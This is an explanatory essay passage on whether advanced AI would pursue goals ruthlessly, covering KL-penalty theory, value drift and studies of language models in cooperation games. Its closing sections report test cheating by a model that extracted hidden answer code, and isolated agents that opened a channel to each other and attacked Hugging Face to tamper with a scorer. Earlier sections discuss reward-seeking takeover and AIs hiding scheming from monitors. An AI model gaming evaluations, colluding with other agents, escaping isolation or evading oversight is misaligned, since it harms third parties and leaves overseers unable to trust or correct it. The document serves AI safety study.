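4. A superintelligence has to go far beyond what people know. It will therefore rely on search and be ruthless, unless somebody invents a technique to prevent this.

Byrnes thinks this holds whichever technology reaches superintelligence first. Either language models remain imitators and some other kind of AI becomes superintelligent, or someone finds a way to give language models the full power of search. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI.

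Byrnes calls search ruthless because it exploits any gap between a goal as written and what its author meant. A system searching for ways to make a person happy may decide to drug her by force, and a penalty for lying in effect penalizes getting caught. He says that people who built planning and reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant saw this constantly.

People also plan ahead, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to our evolved social instincts, so his claim is about AIs that lack a substitute for them. He thinks a substitute probably exists, though he can't rule out that a kind mind needs a human body and a human childhood. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he finds the problem less intractable than Yudkowsky does.

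A commenter on the essay doubts that search has to be ruthless even by default. A planner judges its plans by concepts it has learned, and those could include loyalty or keeping promises. The commenter grants that a long search might find plans that the planner wrongly judges to be loyal. But a planner prone to this error would misjudge its plans in other ways too, and would often fail. Developers may therefore have to solve much of this problem just to make the system competent.

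### Centuries in a sealed box

Byrnes bases his claim that imitation can't go far beyond human knowledge on a comparison with human history. Since 30,000 BC, people have built up science and industry with much the same brains and no outside teacher. He asks us to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, and whether they would have made comparable progress when we opened it after the equivalent of thousands of years.

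The models might write textbooks on their discoveries and reread them when needed, while their networks stayed the same. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. In the discussion of his follow-up essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who understands matrices. A student would build that understanding over weeks of reading, as her brain changed. The model, whose network stays the same, has to make sense of the sentence within the fixed number of processing steps it performs for each new word.

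One commenter replies that the model can write explanations for itself. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so a long chain of reasoning isn't limited to that fixed number of steps, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes it can easily use. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook for the model to make sense of from scratch. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote this, but he expects later language models to fail it too.

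If notes aren't enough, the networks themselves have to change, and there must be a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if the AIs kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would build up until the whole project failed. They would have to keep what worked, as measured by some objective, and this brings consequentialist search into the learning process. The influence of the human data would shrink over the centuries.

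If each century in the box adds a tenth as much training data as the AIs started with, and all data count equally, the human share of the data falls to 91% after one century, 50% after ten and 10% after ninety. The human data's influence may not match its share, because a little data can sometimes change a network a lot.

Developers already train language models with a growing amount of reinforcement learning, and another commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if the models stayed kind once it dominated their training. He replied that what matters is how much of the original imitation is left, which the computing power spent on each stage doesn't measure. He would definitely be confused if a company used no human data and still got a kind system. He would probably be confused if a model stayed kind when its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might also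 be confused if models began to produce results that had a probability of around 10^−100 before reinforcement learning, however cleverly one sampled from them.

### Can character training keep up?

One reply is that developers could keep teaching good values alongside new knowledge. They already use character training, which teaches a model to behave according to a written description of a good character. If this made up 5% of the training in every century, its share of the new data would not shrink however long the box remained closed. A commenter who proposes this thinks it more than 50% likely that AIs would stay nice, but is less confident about superintelligence. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions a similar scheme in which a deployed model gets a small amount of character training every day.

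Byrnes objects that character training works only because the model already knows from human text how honest and helpful people behave. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would teach it to lie. The further a network drifts from human text, the less reason to expect the method to work. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can now instil a concept like harmlessness with a few examples, because the model has already learned this human concept, but doubts that this will make a superintelligence safe.

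Developers could instead have a separate AI, which never changes, judge the behaviour of the one that learns. Byrnes thinks strong training against a fixed judge would teach the learner to fool it, while gentle training would be too weak to reverse the drift. His objection holds only if no strength in between would work. Another commenter suggests using judges as capable as the AI they assess, but then the judges would have to keep their values too.

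The commenter who proposed continued character training also points out that people interpret new experience through the values they already have. After a failed treatment, a doctor who cares about her patients learns how to treat the next patient better, while a doctor who cares only about her reputation may learn how to hide failures. If AIs learned like the first doctor, further learning would strengthen their kindness.

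Byrnes replies that people keep beliefs and desires separate in a way that language models don't. A surprising observation corrects what a person believes without changing what she wants. When an AI enters an unexplored field, learning to predict what happens there doesn't settle what it should do. This leaves open whether the AI's existing values could settle that question, as the doctor's do.

An AI that reflects on its values may revise them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of a system with the goals of being helpful, harmless and honest. When these conflict, the system might put one above the others, or replace all three with a simpler principle that seems to explain them. Utilitarians do this too, starting from ordinary moral intuitions and ending up caring mainly about total welfare. This may lead them to care about animals, but an extreme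 version that aims only to eliminate suffering could justify mass murder.

Values can also drift through ordinary work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and negotiators often become more manipulative. If many copies of an AI share one memory, values can spread between them. A copy that wants lasting influence has a reason to write things into the memory that will make later copies want it too, while a copy that only wants to do today's job well doesn't. Goals like lasting influence may therefore spread more easily than kindness. The essay recommends limiting how far a system can change after release, and storing what it learns as text that people can read.

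### Other ways to learn

Byrnes's argument also depends on imitation and search being the only ways for an AI to become highly capable. He says that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it can't rule out a method nobody has thought of yet.

A commenter suggests that an AI could think about a problem for a very long time, keep the best results that aren't ruthless, and train on them. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate, because the AI would sometimes train on a mistake and then build on it. He says that if the method did work, it might be a better outcome than the one he expects. The commenter also suggests conventional programs that call on language models at many points. Byrnes doubts that such a program could handle an entire new science if the models' networks contained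 none of it.

Others ask why an AI couldn't imitate the way people invent things. A perfect imitator of people from 30,000 BC would eventually invent writing, as people did, and it would also have their social instincts. Byrnes answers that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but not at imitating how the person changes during that month when the subject is new to the models. As a commenter points out, this is a failure of today's imitators and doesn't show that imitation must fail. A better imitator that learned to invent as people do might go far beyond human data and still be kind.

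### The price of departing from an imitator

Companies already try to keep language models close to human data during reinforcement learning. They deduct a penalty from the reward when the system departs from the original model, which has learned only to predict. If the system takes a course of action *x* with probability π(*x*), and the original model gives it probability β(*x*), the penalty is proportional to

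$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log_2\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}.$$

This quantity is called the KL divergence, measured here in bits. If the original model gives a course of action zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any system that sometimes takes it. But if the model gives it a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, the divergence is only 20 bits for a system that takes it every time, and about 9 bits for one that takes it half the time.

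In the warehouse, honest work earned 500 points over the remaining 1,000 days, and controlling the keypad earned 1,000. If the penalty is 1 point per bit, a 20-bit takeover still leaves the agent 480 points better off. The developer would have to set the penalty above 25 points per bit to deter it. At that rate, a harmless 20-bit improvement wouldn't be worth making unless it earned more than 500 points. Both actions get the same penalty because it depends on how unusual an action is, regardless of how much harm it does.

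Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator will give simple harmful behaviour more probability than one might expect. Suppose a Bayesian imitator has studied a million days of work by human warehouse managers, during which there was no power cut and no manager touched the keypad. One hypothesis is that managers always work honestly. Another is that they work honestly until the first power cut and then type a 1 into the keypad every day. Both fit the records equally well, so if the second one's program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at 2^−20 of the first one's.

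When the power fails for the first time, the imitator therefore still assigns the takeover a probability of roughly one in a million, although no manager would do it. A million more days of records won't lower that probability unless they include a power cut, and even then some other event will be new. The imitator's uncertainty is reasonable in situations it has no data on. The danger comes from an agent that searches for whatever earns the most reward among everything to which the imitator assigns some probability.

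The penalty also measures distance from the imitator, but we care about distance from the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it a one in a million chance. A system that also takes it one time in a million matches the imitator and incurs no penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

### What the theorem and the experiment found

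The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes this precise for an imitator ξ that uses the universal prior. Let *U* be the agent's utility function and *E* an event that has just happened for the first time after a history *h*. For any value *v* below the best achievable, there is a policy π that scores more than *v*, by the imitator's own predictions, with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big).$$

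Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ(*h*) is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history, and *d* is a constant that accounts for the length of the planning code. A utility function that adds up rewards takes very little code. The last term is harder to estimate, though one can often choose a *v* that makes it small by accepting less reward.

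The bound doesn't depend on how many human actions the imitator has studied or how long the agent will act. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't yet occurred, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

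The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy with low KL divergence exists, but training might not find it, and the theorem concerns an ideal imitator. To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, to play a teacher in a written conversation. A copy without this training played the student. The teacher received more reward when another program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

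With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also learned to leave out blank lines, so that more empty exchanges fitted into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. With the smaller budget, the teacher managed this only part of the time.

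GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time with the larger budget and 85% with the smaller one. The silences were no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the same budget had to cover more words. A limit on the average divergence per word can therefore seem strict even when the total divergence it permits is enough for a complete change of behaviour.

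With a budget of 10 nats, the trained model can adopt behaviour that the original model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the original model overestimated how often people do this, and training exploited the mistake. But a silent teacher is hardly dangerous, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that plans which earn nearly the maximum reward are usually simple. Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak to confirm the theorem directly.

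The penalty also limits what an AI can achieve. If the original model had only a 10^−100 chance of producing some discovery, a system that reliably produced it would incur a penalty of at least 332 bits. A limit high enough to allow that would also allow a takeover with a penalty of 20 bits. A discovery can be hard to imitate because it takes many steps that nobody has taken before, whereas "type in a 1 every day" is easy to describe.

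Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose that under one hypothesis a manager would ship an order with probability 0.9 and hold it with probability 0.1, while under another the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator ships with probability 0.6, holds with probability 0.1, and asks a person with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a system that stays within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the real person. Anything the person would never do then gets a probability of zero and is ruled out.

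Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. It might often need help at first, but the probability that it asks falls fast enough that the sum of the cubed probabilities over time stays finite. Cohen and colleagues expect it to perform at a decently superhuman level without catastrophe, though they accept that it would fall short of the best possible performance. Their approach therefore doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects developers to keep going until they have the full power of search.

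### Is kindness a natural result of learning?

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares argued that human kindness depends on how evolution happened to solve the problem of cooperation, so the need to cooperate might not make AIs kind once human data had lost its influence. In his account, our ancestors lived in small groups of rough equals and couldn't calculate in each case whether helping would benefit them, and they probably understood other people's feelings partly by using the same brain machinery that produced their own. An AI under pressure to cooperate might instead learn to calculate when cooperation would benefit it.

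A critic of Byrnes's essay argues that people aren't so special. Humans had to seem like good allies to others who were skilled at spotting false ones, and for most people the easiest way to do that was to be good allies. The critic says that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly in the long run. Developers could apply similar pressure to AIs with better tools, since they can record everything an AI does, examine its network and rerun the same situation with changes.

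Byrnes answers that a clever ruthless agent can notice whatever a kind agent does to succeed and do the same. For example, a person who wanted nothing but grandchildren could copy every useful thing that loving parents do. Training that rewards behaviour should therefore favour neither agent at best, and would favour the ruthless one wherever cheating goes unnoticed. He suggests that evolution produced love anyway because it couldn't build the desire for grandchildren directly into a brain, and because people aren't clever enough at long-term planning for such a desire to work well.

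The copying argument holds only if nobody can look inside the agent. Byrnes accepts that tools for reading neural networks matter, but he thinks they would mostly reveal scheming that developers don't know how to remove. In his view, retraining the AI from scratch would produce the same result, and penalising the thoughts the tools detected would teach the AI to hide them. The critic replies that checks can improve along with the AIs, as people's checks on each other did during human evolution. But those people were checking others about as clever as themselves, and a superintelligence would be harder for people to check.

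Commenters also disagree about how kind people are. Byrnes imagines an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter during a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. He expects that more than 90% of mothers would comfort their daughters. One commenter accepts this but says that many people don't look after their dying parents, and that concern for others is often too weak to outweigh convenience. An AI that learned kindness from people may also have learned to make exceptions when kindness is inconvenient. Another commenter fears that people would then end up like farm animals, or like the species we have driven extinct even though we liked them.

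### Would a little kindness be enough?

People often wipe out a species because saving it would mean giving up something they want more. A superintelligence with the resources of the solar system might have to give up almost nothing to spare humanity. In replies to Soares in 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a very slight concern for people could be enough for it to spare them, and that such concern is plausible because people have it for many weaker creatures. That year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%.

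The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible, but valued people's survival at more than that fraction of the Sun's output, would leave us our sunlight if that were all it had to give up. Stopping an agent from seizing power in the first place takes far more concern for people. In the earlier example, an agent that was certain to win cooperated only if it valued people's welfare at more than 45% of its own.

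Yudkowsky replied to this line of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He pointed out that the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't give a stranger 77 dollars, although that is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Being able to spare something easily doesn't make an agent willing to give it up. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI's wealth alone would save us, but Christiano's argument starts from an AI that cares about us a little.

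However, sunlight may not be the largest loss to an AI that lets people live. Suppose that people, if left free, had a one in a million chance of building a rival AI that would take half of everything. The expected loss would be about 1,000 times the value of the sunlight. An AI that valued our survival only slightly more than the sunlight might still kill us, or it might take away our computers and let us live. People could also die in the takeover itself, before the AI controlled any resources it could leave to us.

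A slight concern also has to be for the right thing. Soares doubts that an AI's values would include anything close enough to what we mean by kindness. The AI might be satisfied with a few preserved brains, or with creatures it found easier to please than people. If it also cared slightly about many other things, it might need the Earth for some of those instead.

If learning in the sealed box only diluted human values, as in the arithmetic above, their share would take about 22 billion centuries to fall below one part in 2.2 billion. But training needn't shrink every value in proportion. It could turn a concern for people into a concern for something else, or remove it completely if it repeatedly reduced the AI's reward. Training would do little to remove a concern that almost never reduced the reward, but for the same reason developers would have had few chances to see what the AI was really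 concerned about.

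## Do more capable language models cooperate more or less?

Researchers can give weaker and stronger language models the same game and compare their choices, though nobody can yet observe how centuries of further learning would affect an AI's kindness. Usually a short text explains the rules, the model names its move, and a program counts the points. The results conflict, partly because researchers define greater capability differently. Some let a model reason longer before it answers, while others compare new models with old ones or rank models by a general test.

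### Does reasoning make a model less generous?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Four players have 100 points each, and each either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The pot doubles, and all four share it equally. A player who contributes loses 50 points, and each of the others gains 50. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200, and if nobody does, each keeps 100.

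OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round trials when it answered immediately. Li and Shirado then had it reason step by step before answering, a method called chain of thought. Its contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58%. The model and the game stayed the same, so the extra reasoning or the request for it must have caused the drop. The request itself may have mattered, because asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong.

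Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
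| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every case, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it tests one model with extended thinking off and on, and cooperation there fell by only four to six trials in a hundred. The other rows compare separately released models, so differences in training could account for part of the drop. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

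The instructions didn't tell the models what to aim for. A model that contributes less after thinking may have become more selfish, or it may be treating the question as an economics exercise with a known answer. Language models learn from textbooks, where the answer for a selfish player in a single round is to defect.

Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds to see how the two kinds of model affect each other, running each mix 100 times. All-GPT-4o groups gained an average of 3,932 points by contributing, out of a possible 4,000, while all-o1 groups gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started out contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. The models became more alike as they played, but the group's contribution rate settled below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The models didn't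 know how many rounds they would play, or at first that they would play more than one, so o1 initially had little reason to build goodwill with its partners.

The phrase "calculated greed" comes from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. People who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who took longer, and the researchers concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Because quick deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, the researchers also told some participants to hurry and others to wait. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated this test and found almost no difference in contributions when they counted everyone, including the many people who had missed the deadline. The evidence that thinking makes people selfish is therefore weak, and it gives little reason to expect the same of AI. The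 experiment on GPT-4o is better controlled, because researchers can make a model write a set number of reasoning steps.

### Reasoning models with the power to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose one of two groups. It then decided how many tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, each member got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If all seven joined that group and contributed everything, each would earn 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40.

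The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed the most, roughly matching the average of 18.3 among people in an earlier experiment of similar design. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, giving five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. The reasoning o1-mini produced was that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where nobody could punish it.

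One result points the other way. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, from low to medium to high, its contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 to 12.6. They could afford only one run at high effort, compared with five for most models, so this may be chance. Contributing more didn't make the agents better off. At high effort they earned 37 tokens a round, less than if none of them had contributed or punished anyone, probably because each punishment destroyed a total of four tokens.

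Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the instructions as a story and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected. This makes it less likely that the original wording had triggered a memorised answer, though the story could still trigger one learned from the textbook version of the game.

### When helping costs nothing

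In these games a player has to give something up to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that sacrifice. Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by the others. An agent lost nothing by asking for information, sending copies of its own, or submitting finished tasks. Every agent was instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed 204 tasks, which the paper treats as the optimum.

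They tested eight models, with five runs each. To find out why a model fell short, they also ran two other versions. In one, a program made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. In the other, a program answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the optimum.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
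|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Across eight models, the correlation between this rating and performance in the ordinary game was 0.16. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 71% of the time (p = 0.71). But eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

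Unwillingness to help doesn't fully explain why o3, the stronger model, reached only 17% while o3-mini reached 50%. In the automated version where the agents only had to share, both models did about equally badly. In the ordinary game, o3 also submitted only 45% of the tasks it had the information to complete, compared with 95% for o3-mini. However, automating the requests may not measure willingness alone. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, so the change in how requests arrived may have affected its behaviour.

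OpenAI's o3 seems to have withheld information on purpose. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. It called one item "a great bargaining chip", although no agent in the game charged for anything. When agents received a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each item they shared, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks, or about half the optimum.

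This failure differs from the one that the argument from AIXI predicts. An ideal agent rewarded for the group's revenue would have shared everything, because sharing helped the group and had no downside. Even an agent that cared only about its own tasks would have lost nothing by sending the information. It looks more as if o3 bargained out of habit when bargaining made everyone worse off.

### Differences between developers

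Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played similarly in games that reward coordination or strategic skill. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, generation or ability to reason.

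OpenAI's newer models cooperated less than its older ones, while Google's cooperated more. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. If capability alone determined how much a model cooperates, both series should have moved in the same direction. Differences in training are the likelier explanation, though which differences matter can't be determined from the study.

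Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but the two groups faced different opponents. Sixteen models, including the Haikus, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine most advanced models played only fixed strategies, and played each combination once. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less when it meets more defectors, so the difference in opponents may explain the gap. This objection doesn't apply to the trends at OpenAI and Google, because all six models in those trends were among the sixteen. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 51,906 reported in total but 54,560 for the sixteen models alone.

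How a model plays the last round can suggest why it cooperates. Many of the games had ten rounds, a number given in the instructions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and at least 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. A selfish player that builds a good reputation and exploits it at the end would do the same, as in the game-theoretic model by Kreps and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, when people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If about three in five of its opponents cooperated in round nine, the same pattern would produce a rate of about 57% in round ten, which would mean that it did not treat the last round differently.

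Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the model may just not apply backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro behaves like the trading agent that is honest for profit. Opus 4.6 could be like the agent that cares or the one that hasn't thought of cheating, and we can't tell which from these games.

### What do newer models do?

The leading models in all these studies, even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, now have successors. GPT-4o, o1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are several generations old. There is less research on later models, and it is recent, but it suggests that whether a model cooperates more or less may be too simple a question.

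Stronger models seem to adjust more to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a repeated game. The models cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% of the time with those who had a bad one. They also tended to respond more to the partner's strategy than models without reasoning did.

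Many smaller models hardly respond to a game's incentives. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 29% when their partners changed. A version of Qwen, a model from Alibaba, cooperated in every round under both conditions, and the rate for Google's Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%. A high rate of cooperation in a weak model may therefore mean only that it doesn't respond to the incentives. A stronger model that does respond to them may cooperate less in some games, even if it gives the same weight to others' interests.

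Giving a model a longer record of past rounds can also make it cooperate less. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in almost every round regardless of how many past rounds it was shown. Each result is an average of three runs. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, amplifies the effect.

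Other experiments test whether models cooperate more with agents like themselves, as evidential reasoners should. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was to them and had them play a prisoner's dilemma. The scores led some models to cooperate, but GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, when the score was 80%, but never at higher scores, where an evidential reasoner would have the most reason to cooperate.

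*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) covers some of the most recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each model faced choices that traded its own gains against another agent's. When a choice could lead to one of the agents being discontinued, Sol acted roughly as if it were maximizing their combined credits, even if that meant either agent would be discontinued. This corresponds to a weight *w* of about 1 on the other agent's welfare. Sol gave more weight to the other agent's credits when its actions were public, so reputation accounts for some of its generosity. Its cooperation with copies of itself didn't appear to result from its ability to predict what they would do.

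### Can training produce cooperation?

A training experiment supports the view that a more adaptable agent can become more cooperative. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and their colleagues used reinforcement learning to train sequence models, a class of networks that includes language models. Each agent was self-interested. Because it met many different kinds of partner, it learned to work out during an episode which kind it had and to choose its best response.

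That skill also makes an agent vulnerable to extortion. If a partner makes it clear that it will deliver in full only when the agent is unusually generous, an agent that always looks for the best reply will give in. But when both sides adapt in this way, each can put pressure on the other, and Weis and colleagues found that the agents learned to cooperate as a result. The agents didn't need the built-in model of how their partners learn that earlier methods had assumed.

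The agents' cooperation depends on incentives, so it may not extend to a person who can't put pressure on them. But the result counts against the claim that selfish agents cooperate only because they are too limited to do better. These agents started to cooperate after they became better at exploiting what they learned about each other.

### Cheating on evaluations

A model neither gains nor loses anything in a game described in a prompt, so its choices there may be weak evidence of what it would do when an outcome matters to the objective it learned in training. Tests of practical work come somewhat closer to that situation, because in training developers reward models for completing similar tasks.

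METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the rules of the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

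Sol cheated often enough to make its ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the longer tasks. It considers none of these estimates robust. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

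Finding such flaws takes skill, so a more capable model will have more opportunities to cheat even if it is no more inclined to. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR's finding fits the tampering argument, in which an agent leaves the keypad alone until it can work out how to use it. But Sol may have cheated out of habit, as Turner's account allows, rather than because it wants a high score for its own sake.

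In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method.

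Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. According to Wijk and his coauthors, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the other agents and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

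Some agents ran experiments for the group that risked failing their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse, though other agents often recruited those with little left to lose. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain their willingness. Agents like these might well have looked highly cooperative in a public goods game. In this case, their cooperation with each other harmed Hugging Face and the developer whose rules they were breaking, so a high score in games between AIs doesn't guarantee good behaviour towards people.

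Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They caught these copies making mistakes, and they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They didn't study how training had produced the behaviour. They also didn't run weaker models under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the incident whether less capable agents would have behaved better or merely failed.

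In June, METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule this out. Sol had already shown considerable awareness that METR was testing it.
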